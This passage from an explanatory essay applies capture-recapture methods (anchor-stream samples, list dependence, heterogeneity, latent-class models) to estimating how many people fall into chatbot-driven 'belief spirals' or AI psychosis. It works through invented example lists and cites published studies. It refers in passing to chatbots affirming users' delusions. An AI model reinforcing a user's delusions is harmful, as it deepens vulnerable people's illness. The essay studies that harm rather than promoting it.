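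A false case differs from a linkage error because it would stay on the list even if researchers matched every record perfectly. A support group may register a troll who has invented a story. A researcher may misread a note about a patient who uses ChatGPT for work and count that patient as a case. A patient may have delusions about AI without ever having talked to a chatbot. The keyword search and diagnosis rule in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* left 73 patients, and the raters rejected 45 of them, so without their review 62% of the list would have been false by their judgement.

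Suppose that a quarter of the people on each invented list are false cases and that none of them appear on both. The register really holds 300 cases and the clinic list 225, and the overlap is still 24:

300 × 225 / 24 = 2,812

The true total is therefore about 2,800, not 5,000. Each list shrinks by a quarter, but the total falls by 44% because the formula multiplies their sizes. The formula counts a false case on one list as a genuine case that the other list missed, so false cases add many more unseen cases to the estimate.

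The result changes if false cases can appear on both lists. A man with a long-standing psychotic illness might join the support group and tell his doctor about the chatbot, even if the chatbot never affirmed his delusions. If six of the 24 people in the overlap are false cases, the calculation becomes 300 × 225 / 18 = 3,750. Researchers therefore need to know how many false cases are in the overlap as well as on each list.

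It is safer to apply the same case definition to every record, preferably before anyone knows which ones match, than to check only the unmatched records because a person on two lists seems more credible. Checkers will reject some genuine cases by mistake, and if those all come from outside the overlap, the estimated total will be too low.

### Correcting a list with a random sample

Checking every record may cost too much. In *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show how to correct a list that contains false cases by checking a random sample of the whole population, which they call an "anchor stream". This sample replaces the second list. Because it is drawn at random, being on the first list cannot affect a person's chance of being selected.

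Their example concerns 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported that the cancer had returned in 83 of them, but some of these reports were wrong, and some recurrences had not been reported. Trained staff reviewed the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random from the 1,029.

- Of the 200, 17 were among the 83 reported patients. The cancer had really returned in 14 of the 17, or 82.4%. Applied to all 83 reports, this gives about 68 true recurrences.
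- The other 183 had no report. The cancer had returned in 17 of them, or 9.3%. Applied to all 946 patients without a report, this gives about 88 more.

The total is 156, with a 95% interval of about 119 to 199. Treating every report as correct and using Chapman's version of the two-list formula would have given 178. The random sample alone gives 160, with a wider interval of 113 to 206, so the hospital reports added some information.

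In simulations with 100 true cases among 1,000 people and a random sample of 100 people, the uncorrected formula gave an average estimate of 138 cases when 72% of the reports were true and 303 when only 33% were. The corrected estimate averaged about 100 both times, but when only 33% of the reports were true, it was hardly more precise than an estimate from the random sample alone.

Ge and colleagues can also combine several unreliable lists into one before making the correction, even if the lists influence one another. Researchers studying belief spirals could therefore pool a register, clinical notes and company data. They would still need a list of the whole population to sample from, and a way to establish whether each person they sample is a true case. They would have to interview people and, with permission, read their chat logs, because medical notes often omit the chatbot.

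The rarity of AI psychosis is a bigger obstacle. The cancer had returned in about 15% of the Atlanta patients, whereas the 28 Vanderbilt patients reported by Psychiatric News were 0.013% of those in mental health care there. Even if the true number were ten times higher, a random sample of 200 patients would probably contain no cases. The method would work better in a smaller group with a higher rate, such as everyone who enters hospital with a first psychotic episode, but the result would apply only to that group.

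### Matching without sharing names

Privacy laws restrict when a hospital can give a chatbot company the names of its patients with psychosis. In the United States, HIPAA generally requires a patient's written permission, or a waiver from a review board, before a hospital gives researchers identifiable records. The European Union's data protection law lets organisations use health data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or research with safeguards. A chat log that reveals someone's delusions is arguably health data too, so the company faces similar limits on what it can send back.

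Permission to use records may also come with limits on what researchers can publish. The authorities allowed the Danish team to search psychiatric notes without patients' consent, but the team withheld any count below five in case readers could identify someone. In the invented data, six people are on all three lists. If there had been only four, researchers following the Danish rule could not have published that number, and nobody could have checked their estimate without it.

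Organisations can match records without exchanging names by using hashed identifiers. Each organisation runs email addresses or phone numbers through the same function, which turns each one into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. Identical addresses produce identical strings, so a third party can compare the strings without seeing the addresses. An ordinary hash is weak protection, because anyone can hash millions of likely addresses and look for the same strings. The organisations therefore add a secret key that the third party doesn't have.

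Hashing also turns similar names, such as "Jon" and "John", into unrelated strings. A nickname or a second email address therefore causes a missed match, which raises the estimated total. Researchers can reduce the problem by encoding fragments of each name, so that similar names produce similar codes, but those codes make the names easier for an attacker to recover.

Private set intersection is a group of cryptographic methods that let two organisations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Some versions reveal only the number of shared entries, which is enough for the two-list formula. A hospital and a company could learn that 24 people were on both their lists without learning who they were. But nobody could then review doubtful pairs of records, and the company couldn't tell if two of its accounts belonged to the same patient. The organisations would have to remove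 duplicates and false cases before the comparison, and estimate the linkage errors from a smaller group of people who had agreed to share their records with researchers.

Researchers can avoid linking the lists by asking the people on one list whether they are on the other. If clinics ask their 300 patients whether they have joined the support group's register and 24 say yes, the estimated total is again 5,000. No names leave the clinic. Some patients will conceal their membership, which raises the estimate, and others may confuse the register with another online group, which lowers it.

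Asking the support group's members about the clinic is less reliable. They know whether they saw a psychiatrist, but not whether the psychiatrist wrote down anything about a chatbot. If 32 members say they have been to the clinic but only 24 are on its list of cases, counting all 32 as matches lowers the estimate from 5,000 to 3,750.

### The UCSF-Stanford study of patients' chat logs

Linking records is much easier when patients give their chat logs to the hospital that treats them, since the hospital already knows whose logs they are. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University planned a study that would use this approach. López González reported before it began that the teams intended to compare the chat logs of people with mental illness to their psychiatric history and treatment records. Stanford's earlier study of 19 users had detailed logs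 but no diagnoses.

By autumn 2026 the UCSF team was inviting patients at the university's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics to send in their logs, according to UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. The team had not reported any results. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident and one of the doctors who described Ms. A, leads the study. He wants to know whether depression, mania and psychosis leave recognizable signs in a person's messages, such as changes in their choice of words or in how much they write. He hopes companies could eventually use such signs to detect a crisis and restrict access to the chatbot or, for a child, alert the parents.

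Consent doesn't guarantee complete records. A patient may have deleted the worst conversations or used a second account. The treatment records may have gaps too. UCSF's *Focus Areas*, which describes the work of Sarma's research group, notes that people with serious mental illness often receive care at several institutions, and that their behavioural health records are fragmented and clinicians at other institutions often can't see them. A national clinic list would have the same fragmentation, so a patient treated at three hospitals could appear on it three times.

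The study aims to understand illness rather than count cases, and it covers only people already receiving care. It could still help estimate the share of cases that patients' notes capture, a figure the counting methods lack. If 40 participants' logs showed a belief spiral and only 10 of those participants had a chatbot mentioned in their earlier notes, the notes would have captured a quarter of the cases in that group. The share among all patients would probably be lower, because people willing to send a psychiatrist their chat logs are also more likely to have mentioned the chatbot in an appointment.

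## When appearing in one list changes the chance of appearing in another

The two-list formula gives a reliable total only if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Statisticians call such an effect list dependence. Suppose the support group persuaded 12 of the 24 people on both its register and the clinic list to see a doctor, and they would not have gone otherwise. Without those visits, the clinic list would have 288 people and the overlap would be 12, so the formula would give 400 × 288 / 12 = 9,600 people instead of 5,000.

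### How lists become linked

Dependence is positive when people on one list are more likely than others to be on the second. Referral is the most obvious cause, and it can go in either direction. The Human Line Project sends people to counselling services, and a doctor who sees a patient with a chatbot delusion may recommend a support group. The extra overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are, so the estimated total is too low.

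News coverage can also link the two lists, even without any contact between the support group and the clinics. A man who recognizes himself in a newspaper article may join the register and later tell his doctor about the chatbot. This links the lists because only some people read the article. If everyone in a spiral read it and reacted alike, both lists would grow but stay independent. Differences in how severe people's spirals are can link lists in much the same way.

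Dependence is negative when people on one list are less likely than others to be on the second. A patient who spends weeks in hospital without a phone can't post on a forum or answer a questionnaire. A company that bans an account and deletes its logs can't find that person in a later search. If the crisis that led to the ban also led the family to contact the register, registered people will be missing from the company's list unusually often. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) adds that clinics serving separate areas rarely share patients.

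Negative dependence makes the estimated total too high. If hospital stays kept 12 of the clinics' patients off the register, then without those stays the register would have had 412 people and the overlap would have been 36. The estimated total would then be 412 × 300 / 36 = 3,433. Both kinds of dependence can also occur together. A support group may send some members to a doctor while hospital stays keep other people offline, and we can't tell from an overlap of 24 which effect is larger.

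### The odds-ratio calculation

An odds ratio expresses the net effect as one number. Of the people on the register, 24 are on the clinic list and 376 are not, so their odds of being on the clinic list are 24 to 376. For people who are not on the register, the odds are 276 to the number of unseen cases. The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second. It equals 1 if the lists are independent, and it is higher for positive dependence and lower for negative dependence. Rearranging gives:

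unseen = odds ratio × (register only × clinic only) / both

unseen = odds ratio × (376 × 276) / 24 = odds ratio × 4,324

| Odds ratio | Unseen cases | Total | Share of unregistered cases on the clinic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,081 | 1,757 | 20.3% |
| 0.5 | 2,162 | 2,838 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 4,324 | 5,000 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 8,648 | 9,324 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 17,296 | 17,972 | 1.6% |

All five rows fit the data equally well, because each reproduces the 376, the 276 and the 24 exactly. They differ only in the number of people nobody has recorded.

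In every row, 6% of registered people are on the clinic list. The last column is probably the easiest to argue about, because someone who knows the support group well may have an opinion on whether unregistered people are about as likely to be on the clinic list, or only a quarter as likely. The 12 referrals in the first example correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.1, so even a moderate dependence can nearly double the total.

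### What a third list can settle

The company's list lets researchers estimate, rather than assume, how strongly the register and the clinic list are linked among flagged users, but they still have to assume how much that link differs among people the company never flagged. The odds ratio between the two lists is 4.5 among flagged users, and the total of 23,014 assumes the same ratio among unflagged people. If the ratio among unflagged people were 2.25, the total would be 12,115, and if it were 9, the total would be 44,812.

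Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that this problem is unavoidable. They treat unrecorded cases as missing data. Even with unlimited records, researchers could learn only what share of the recorded people falls into each combination of lists, not what share of all cases has been recorded. To estimate that, they need an assumption about how recorded and unrecorded people are related, known as the identifying assumption. Two models with different identifying assumptions can fit the recorded data identically but give totals that differ by any amount, however large the sample.

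The usual rule sets the highest-order dependence to zero. For two lists, this means the lists are independent, and for three, it means the odds ratios are equal, as assumed above. For four, it means certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, so adding lists can make the assumption harder to judge.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers should not publish a total from a data set if nobody can justify an identifying assumption for it. They say researchers who do accept the usual rule should add as few other restrictions as possible, which for a log-linear model means keeping every pair term. In the invented data, that would mean reporting 23,014, even though this estimate depends on six people.

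Researchers used four lists of people killed in Kosovo to demonstrate the problem. Under the usual rule, the 4,400 recorded deaths imply a total of 16,941, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. They prefer to assume that two of the lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, are independent, which gives a total of 9,691 and an interval of 8,074 to 11,308. Those two lists have 1,528 and 685 people, with 108 on both, so the two-list formula is 1,528 × 685 ÷ 108.

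Their reasons are that the two organizations interviewed refugees in similar places, and that researchers made no overt effort to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to another project. But Human Rights Watch chose some regions because abuses had been reported there, so a person on its list may have been more likely to be on the other list too. An odds ratio of about 1.4 would raise the estimate to 12,942.

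The estimate also depends on which two lists are used. The two-list formula gives between about 5,500 and 7,200 for each of the other five pairs. If Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues are right about their pair, positive dependence affects all the others. That is believable, but the argument for it relies on what they know about the interviews, and the overlaps between lists cannot confirm it.

### Referrals between sources

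Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) warn in *Recapture or Precapture?* that the usual rule often fails when one source refers people to another. They compare referral to netting some fish, setting a few aside and adding them to the second catch. Those fish provide no information about how many are in the lake. Referrals are common in medicine. For example, paediatricians and eye specialists refer children with cataracts to each other, and studies have used the two groups' records as separate lists.

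The main example is the number of people in England who used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10. Three lists, covering drug treatment, arrests for possession and probation, contained 192,551 people. An arrest can lead to probation, and criminal justice services refer people to treatment. Four log-linear models fitted the counts perfectly and gave totals of about 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual rule selects the model that gives 927,000, or 2.7% of everyone aged 15 to 64. That is more than three times the published estimate, and experts considered it infeasible. When a list of prisoners was added, the best-fitting model gave an even higher total of 1.6 million.

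To illustrate this, Jones and colleagues simulated 200,000 people and three independent lists, then referred 20% of the people on the first list and 30% of those on the second to the third. The referrals linked the first two lists, but only among people on the third. The usual assumption, that this link is the same for people on and off the third list, was therefore false. The model with a term for each pair of lists estimated 173,800 people, and the upper limit of its 95% interval was 177,600, below the true total. A model that allowed the link only among people on the third list estimated 198,900.

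Belief spirals could produce the same pattern if a support group and a chatbot both advise people to see a doctor. With the invented data, the model that allows for this gives 346 × 540 / 30 = 6,228 unseen cases and a total of 7,444, less than a third of 23,014. But referrals alone can't explain those counts. If they did, clinic patients from the support group would be less likely than other patients to be on the company's list, because the group's advice could already account for their visit. Instead, six of the 24 patients from the support group are on the company's list, compared with 24 of the 276 others, so something else probably links the lists as well.

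When referrals occur alongside other kinds of dependence, every standard model may be wrong. In a second simulation of 200,000 people, the four models that fitted perfectly gave totals between 152,600 and 877,400, and none of their intervals contained the true number. Jones and colleagues built a model around the actual referrals that gave 199,800, but they could do this only because they had created the data and knew who referred whom.

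One recommendation is to choose lists whose sources don't refer people to one another, or at least to record who referred each person and when. Clinics could ask patients, "Who suggested this appointment?" Researchers could then remove referred patients from the clinic list before making an estimate.

*Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) tested this approach on people who inject drugs in Bristol. The researchers found 2,450 people through drug treatment, a needle exchange and a criminal justice team. Five models fitted equally well but gave totals from 2,740 to 6,890. When the researchers removed 87 people whom the criminal justice team had referred to treatment, the range narrowed to between 3,070 and 5,320. People who have just started treatment may use the other services differently from long-term patients. When the researchers also limited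 the treatment list to people who had just started, the five models gave totals from 2,340 to 3,670.

This was an improvement, but the simplest model then fitted best, and it gave a total of 2,350, 100 fewer people than the researchers had already found. They then accounted for unstable housing, ruled out totals below the number of known cases, and added evidence from drug deaths. Dividing the number of deaths in Bristol by the death rate among people who inject drugs gives an estimate that needs no overlapping lists. Their final figure was 2,770, with an interval of 2,570 to 3,110. To do the same for belief spirals, researchers would need an outcome that official records count reliably and the rate at which spirals lead to it, which they don't yet have.

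### Stating a range of dependence

Researchers can state a range of odds ratios they consider plausible, instead of choosing one, and report every total compatible with that range. Sun and colleagues did this to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. In early 2019, three sources recorded 306 people: a field study whose participants recruited their acquaintances, two drug treatment centres, and a crisis centre with a shelter. Standard log-linear models gave totals from 370 to 880.

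| Assumed odds ratio for every pair of lists | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|
| Between 1/3 and 3 | 313 to 542 |
| Between 1/10 and 10 | 306 to 1,311 |
| Between 1 and 3 | 429 to 561 |
| Between 1 and 10 | 436 to 1,310 |

Sun and colleagues had reason to expect positive dependence, because the field study started with people from treatment centres and syringe exchanges. Ruling out negative dependence raises the lower limit but hardly changes the upper one. With the widest range, the lower limit is the number of people already found.

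The method works better with several lists because the total must fall within the limits for every pair. Suppose each odds ratio in the invented data lies between 1 and 3. Ignoring chance, the total would be between 5,000 and 13,648 based on the register and the clinics, between 6,667 and 18,072 based on the register and the company, and between 6,000 and 16,260 based on the clinics and the company. Only totals from 6,667 to 13,648 fall within all three ranges.

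The same calculation can help judge the estimate of 23,014. For that total to be right, the three odds ratios would have to be about 5.2, 3.9 and 4.3. Anyone who thinks such strong links between lists are unlikely has a good reason to doubt the estimate, and this reason is much easier to discuss than a difference in AIC.

Sun and colleagues tried limiting the highest-order term instead. When they let it change the number of unseen cases by only about 10% in either direction, one method gave an interval of 493 to 2,057 and another gave no upper limit. Limits on pairs are therefore more useful as well as easier to understand. But the researchers still have to choose those limits, and they can't tell from the Brussels data whether 3 or 10 is the right maximum.

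### Gulf War veterans and World Trade Center survivors

In *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data*, Bhuyan and Chatterjee (2022) use three lists to try to estimate how much appearing on one list affects the chance of appearing on another. In their model, some people reach each list independently. For the rest, presence or absence on one list is copied to another, as if a clinic automatically registered its patients with a support group. The model also lets the chance of being listed differ between people.

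Three lists don't provide enough information to estimate that many unknowns. Bhuyan and Chatterjee begin by treating every detection probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then repeatedly simulate the missing information and re-estimate the total.

They first applied the model to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive nerve disease, among American military personnel from the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The lists contained 107 cases, and the model estimated that there were 131 in total. The estimated annual rate rose from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those sent to the Gulf, and from 0.38 to 0.44 among the others. If the model is right, incomplete records had made the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was. But for those sent to the Gulf, the model estimated 53 cases, while five other methods estimated between 40 and 45.

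The second application estimated how many people were in the World Trade Center's towers when the first plane hit on 11 September 2001. Three lists, compiled from survivors who came forward, businesses and the Port Authority, contained 8,965 people. The model gave a total of 13,919, with a 95% interval of 13,733 to 14,112. The other methods gave totals from 8,974 to 14,698. The model's interval is hard to trust because it is fewer than 400 people wide, while the methods' totals differ by more than 5,700.

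In simulations, the model had smaller average errors than competing models, even on data that other models had generated. However, those simulations had only positive dependence, and the model can't represent negative dependence, such as when patients stop posting while in hospital. Its untestable assumption also isn't in a form that an expert on the lists could accept or reject, which is the test Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues set.

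### A random sample as the second list

If the second list is a random sample, the odds ratio is 1, so researchers don't have to guess it. Ge and colleagues used such a sample, called an "anchor stream", for cancer patients in Atlanta. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) describes this design as "the only sure-fire way" to make two lists independent. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains it with the example of a retirement community that offers voluntary disease tests. Residents with symptoms are more likely to volunteer, so the voluntary tests can't show how common the disease is. After voluntary testing closes for the day, researchers test a random sample of all residents.

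Researchers also know the sampling rate. If they sample 1% of a population, each new case they find represents about 100 cases that the first list missed:

total = cases on the first list + new cases in the sample / sampling rate

Lyles and colleagues set several conditions. Researchers must not tell people that they are in the sample until the first list has closed, and almost everyone they select must take part. They must be able to match people across the two lists. Their test must also be free of errors, although Ge and colleagues later relaxed this requirement.

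A support group's register lists cases but not people who were checked and found to be well. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design to lists of this kind. One of its examples combines voluntary flu tests during the winter with blood tests of a random sample in spring, which can detect past infections. A study of belief spirals would also need a way to detect past cases, because many people in the sample will have recovered by the time researchers contact them.

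After the year's register had closed, researchers would select people at random from everyone who used the chatbot that year, including those whose accounts the company has since closed. They would interview the people selected about the whole year and, with permission, read their chat logs. They would apply the same case definition to each person and ask those who met it whether they were on the register.

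The sample would have to be large. Suppose the country has 4 million chatbot users and 5,000 of them had a spiral, including the 400 on the register. A sample of 10,000 users would contain about 12 unregistered cases, and the estimated total would have a standard error of about 1,360. Two standard errors either side of 5,000 gives a range of roughly 2,300 to 7,700. To reduce the standard error to 500, researchers would need about 72,000 users, including about 83 unregistered cases.

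If each interview and log review took an hour and cost $50, a study of that size would cost $3.6 million and take about 40 full-time staff a year. Researchers could save money by sampling likely cases more heavily. Suppose a company's classifier flags 1% of users, and the flagged users include 80% of the unregistered cases. Reviewing 5,000 flagged and 20,000 unflagged users would cost $1.25 million and give a standard error of about 455. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the few cases among the unflagged users.

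Knowing the sampling rate matters more here than having a register. The sample of 72,000 would include only about seven registered people, so the ordinary two-list formula would have a standard error of nearly 1,800. Using the sample alone would give a standard error of about 520, only slightly worse than the 500 from using both. Lyles and colleagues found much larger gains from combining the two sources, but in their simulations the voluntary tests detected a large share of the cases, whereas the register in the invented data includes only 8%.

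Even with a random sample, mistakes in judging cases can distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly classified one healthy user in 1,000 as a case, the sample of 72,000 would contain about 72 false cases, and the estimated total would rise from 5,000 to about 9,000. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent case, which would add little cost because there would be few of them.

Refusals are harder to deal with. If people who had a spiral were half as likely as other users to take part, the estimated total would fall to about 2,700, and nothing in the interviews would reveal the error. Where the law allows it, a company could avoid refusals by reviewing randomly chosen logs without asking users. But the logs alone would support only the loose case definition, and they would cover only that company's users. Sampling the country's 10 million adults would cover every chatbot, but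 the same precision would require about 181,000 people. Most of them wouldn't use chatbots, and their interviews could end after one question.

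## When some people are far harder to detect than others

The two-list formula can be badly wrong even if being on one list never changes anyone's chance of being on the other. It also requires every case to have the same chance of appearing on a given list, but belief spirals range from two weeks of enthusiasm for a theory of physics to months of psychosis. If both lists consist mostly of the same conspicuous people, they overlap heavily and the formula underestimates the total.

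### What makes a spiral visible

Severity probably matters most, because it affects a person's chance of appearing on every list. When someone stops sleeping, loses a job and enters hospital, doctors have something to record, relatives have a reason to contact a support group, and there may be months of alarming messages for a company's classifier to flag. Having relatives who notice the change also makes a person easier to detect, but mainly through the register and the clinics.

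Insight, a person's awareness that the belief may be false, can affect which list they appear on. People tend to look for a support group once they have begun to doubt the chatbot, but a hospital may admit someone who has no doubts. Access to care mainly affects the clinic list, while the choice of chatbot mainly affects the company's list, since a company can't flag conversations on a competitor's product or in logs it has deleted. Language can affect all three lists if the support group, the clinic's staff and the classifier all work best in English.

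A two-list estimate is not biased when some people are easier to find on only one of the lists. Suppose clinics see wealthy people more often, but the register reaches rich and poor equally. The register then holds the same share of the clinics' patients as of all cases, which is enough for the formula to work. The estimated total is too low when the same people are easier to find on both lists, and too high when people who are easier to find on one list are harder to find on the other.

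Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, give an example of the second kind. Two regions have equal populations. People in region A have a 90% chance of being on the first list and a 10% chance of being on the second, and in region B the chances are reversed. With 1,000 people in total, each list would have 500 names, but only 90 of those (18%) would be on both lists, so the formula would give 2,778. A register that reaches mainly young people online and clinics that see mainly older patients could produce the same error. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* warns that assuming equal chances can bias a total "in arbitrary ways".

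### Ten thousand cases that look like 1,670

For belief spirals, the greater risk seems to be an estimate that is too low, because severe cases are easier to find in every source. Suppose a country has 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are severe. (These numbers differ from the earlier invented lists because this example needs a known true total.) Each severe case has a 30% chance of being on the register and the same chance of being on the clinic list. For each milder case, both chances are 1%. The table shows the average result.

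| | Severe | Milder | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| People on each list | 300 | 90 | 390 |
| People on both lists | 90 | 0.9 | 91 |
| Two-list estimate | 1,000 | 9,000 | about 1,670 |

Within each group, the lists are independent. A severe case has a 30% chance of being on the clinic list whether or not it is on the register. The formula gives the right answer for each group separately, but for everyone together it gives a sixth of the true total.

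The error comes from mixing the groups. Severe cases are 10% of all cases but 77% of the people on the register, so a registered person has a 23% chance of being on the clinic list, compared with 3.9% for cases in general. This makes the lists look strongly linked, with an odds ratio of about 9.5, although nobody has referred anyone. A researcher who considered only odds ratios between 1 and 3 would estimate a total of at most about 3,640.

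### Hard to detect or impossible to detect

The 9,000 milder cases are hard to detect, but each could still appear on a list, perhaps because the person mentions the chatbot at a routine appointment. Other people have no chance of appearing on any list. A man might live alone, run an open-weight chatbot on his own computer, where no company has his logs, and never tell anyone about it. Link (2004) points out in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* that if some individuals have a zero chance of detection, researchers can at best estimate the number of the others. Adding a million such men would not change any list. However, a survey of randomly chosen adults might reach him, so whether someone is impossible to detect depends on the sources.

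People with a tiny chance of detection cause almost as much trouble. If researchers somehow knew everyone's chance of appearing on at least one list, they could count a recorded person with a 2% chance as 50 people, but the estimate would then jump by 50 each time they happened to find one. In the example, this method would have a standard error of about 670 for the whole population but only about 31 for the 1,000 severe cases.

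*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) shows that the expected squared error of this method can even be infinite, for instance when people's chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The paper proposes estimating only the "observable population", meaning everyone whose chance of being on at least one list exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the observable population in the example is the 1,000 severe cases. This figure leaves out people below the threshold, but it counts a clearly defined group, unlike 1,670, which is the size of neither group.

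### Dividing cases into groups

The obvious remedy is stratification, which means dividing the recorded people into groups whose members have similar chances of detection, making a separate estimate for each group and adding the results. It works perfectly in the table only because the table uses averages. In a real year, the number of milder cases on both lists would be a whole number. With 90 milder cases on each list, the estimate for milder cases would be 8,100 if one person were on both lists and 4,050 if two were. There is about a 41% chance that nobody would be on both, in which case the formula would divide by zero.

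The groups also have to closely match the real differences in how easily people are detected. If the records label 80% of the severe cases as severe, but also 10% of the milder ones, the group labelled severe gives an estimate of 860 and the other gives 1,057. The total rises only from 1,670 to 1,917, because the 200 severe cases in the second group still make up most of its overlap.

Both lists must record severity in the same way, and independently of how people reached the list. Hospital admission would be a poor measure, since admission is one of the ways onto the clinic list. And adding more characteristics soon exhausts the data. Two levels of severity, two sexes, four age groups and five chatbots make 80 groups, which leaves about one overlapping person per group. (Sparse groups of this kind are also part of the dispute over Peru's death toll.)

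### Models that use recorded characteristics

Researchers can avoid tiny groups by modelling how the chance of detection changes with each person's recorded characteristics, called covariates. Records of 34-year-olds then help estimate the chance of detecting 35-year-olds. The usual regression models assume a particular shape for the relationship between covariates and detection, and a wrong shape biases the estimated total.

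Das and colleagues use machine learning so that they don't have to choose a shape. They assume that two lists are independent among people with the same covariates. For each kind of recorded person, they estimate the share on the first list (q₁), the share on the second (q₂) and the share on both (q₁₂). From these they calculate the chance that such a person is on at least one list:

chance of being recorded = q₁₂ / (q₁ × q₂)

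The two lists in the example contain about 510 different severe cases, with 300 on each list and 90 on both. The chance that a severe case appears on at least one list is therefore (90/510) / (300/510)², or 51%. For milder cases, it is about 2%. Each recorded severe case represents about two severe cases, and each recorded milder case represents about 50 milder ones. Adding these up brings the total back to 10,000.

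Machine learning estimates the three shares imperfectly, and putting them directly into the formula carries the errors into the total. Das and colleagues add a correction that makes the remaining error depend on products of errors, so two small errors produce a much smaller one. The method is called "doubly robust" because it tolerates a poor estimate of either q₁ or q₂, and of either q₁₂ or the chance of being recorded. In simulations of 5,000 people, half of whom were on a list, its 95% intervals contained the true total close to 95% of the time, at levels of error where the uncorrected method's intervals missed it far more often.

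The advantage was less clear when the lists recorded well under half of the population, and the lowest share in the main simulations was 30%. In the example with 10,000 cases, the lists contain about 690 people, or 7%. Das and colleagues also calculate the best precision that any method can achieve under their assumption. This precision is lower when few people are recorded, few are on both lists, or people's chances of being recorded differ widely. Lists of belief spirals would probably have all three problems.

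Double robustness also can't make up for an unrecorded covariate. If severity isn't recorded, the three shares combine severe and milder cases, and the estimate goes back to about 1,670.

Covariates are often recorded for some people and missing for others. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* lists several reasons, including mistrust and linked records that contradict each other. Dropping incomplete records or filling the gaps with guesses can bias the estimated total. The paper's method instead assumes that, among people who match on everything recorded, those with a missing covariate don't differ systematically from the rest. This assumption could easily fail for belief spirals if the people with the most alarming histories are the least willing to describe them.

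### Models with hidden groups

Latent-class models assume that the population consists of several unrecorded groups, that the chance of appearing on each list differs between groups, and that the lists are independent within each group. A computer then searches for groups that would produce the observed overlaps between the lists.

The version in Manrique-Vallier (2016), *Bayesian Population Size Estimation Using Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, doesn't require researchers to choose the number of groups. It allows many groups, but its prior (the probabilities it starts from) puts most people in a few of them. To test it, Manrique-Vallier ran 200 simulations, each with 2,000 people and five lists. A tenth of the people had a 66% to 99% chance of being on each list, and the rest had a 3.3% to 13.2% chance.

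| Method | Average estimate (true total 2,000) | 95% intervals that contained the true total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 825 | 0% |
| Log-linear model chosen by BIC | 13,432 | 0% |
| Latent classes | 1,936 | 92% |
| Stratification with the true groups | 2,015 | 96% |

This result is impressive, but the simulated population consisted of hidden groups with independent lists, as the method assumes. The Kosovo war provides a more independent test. A Serbian organisation, the Humanitarian Law Center, has since compiled what some experts believe is a nearly complete record, with 10,401 deaths for the period. The latent-class method estimated 10,442 deaths from the four lists described earlier, with an interval of 9,020 to 13,637. The log-linear model chosen by BIC did equally well, with 10,335. Compared with the new record, the other log-linear estimates from those lists, 14,300 and 16,941,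 look much too high.

It is less clear why the latent-class method succeeded. Aleshin-Guendel (2020), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation*, proves that the data can determine the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups. Two groups need four lists, so the three from the register, the clinics and the company are too few even for a division into severe and milder cases. The usual software allows five groups by default, which would need ten lists.

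With too few lists, different hidden groups can produce identical data. In one of Aleshin-Guendel's examples, half the population has about a 25% chance of being on each of two lists and the other half has about a 74% chance, so the lists miss 31.6% of people. The overlaps would be exactly the same if 86% of people had a 49.5% chance and the rest had a 99% chance, but the lists would then miss only 21.9%. If the lists contained 1,000 people between them, the total population would be about 1,460 in the first case and 1,280 in the second, and no one could tell which was right by collecting more data of the same kind. Manrique-Vallier's simulation allowed ten groups with only five lists, so it presumably helped that the prior gave more weight to having only a few groups.

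The method also gave unstable results for modern slavery. In Silverman's 2019 analysis, *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, it gave almost no weight to the lower of the two clusters of British totals until he removed the reports made by the public. For the Netherlands, it favoured the high total with six lists and the low one after he merged two of them, whereas forward selection with AIC had favoured the opposite total in each case.

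### Equally good fits, different totals

The problem extends well beyond latent classes. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) shows that reasonable models of unequal detectability can predict almost the same observations from populations of very different sizes. Even a very large sample may not be enough to tell these populations apart.

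His 2004 note gives a numerical example with five attempts to detect each individual. In one model, the logarithm of the odds of detection follows a bell curve. In the other, the probability of detection follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

| Out of 100 recorded individuals | Bell curve for log-odds | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Found once | 38.1 | 38.1 |
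| Found twice | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Found three times | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Found four times | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Found five times | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Never found (in addition to the 100) | 83 | 156 |

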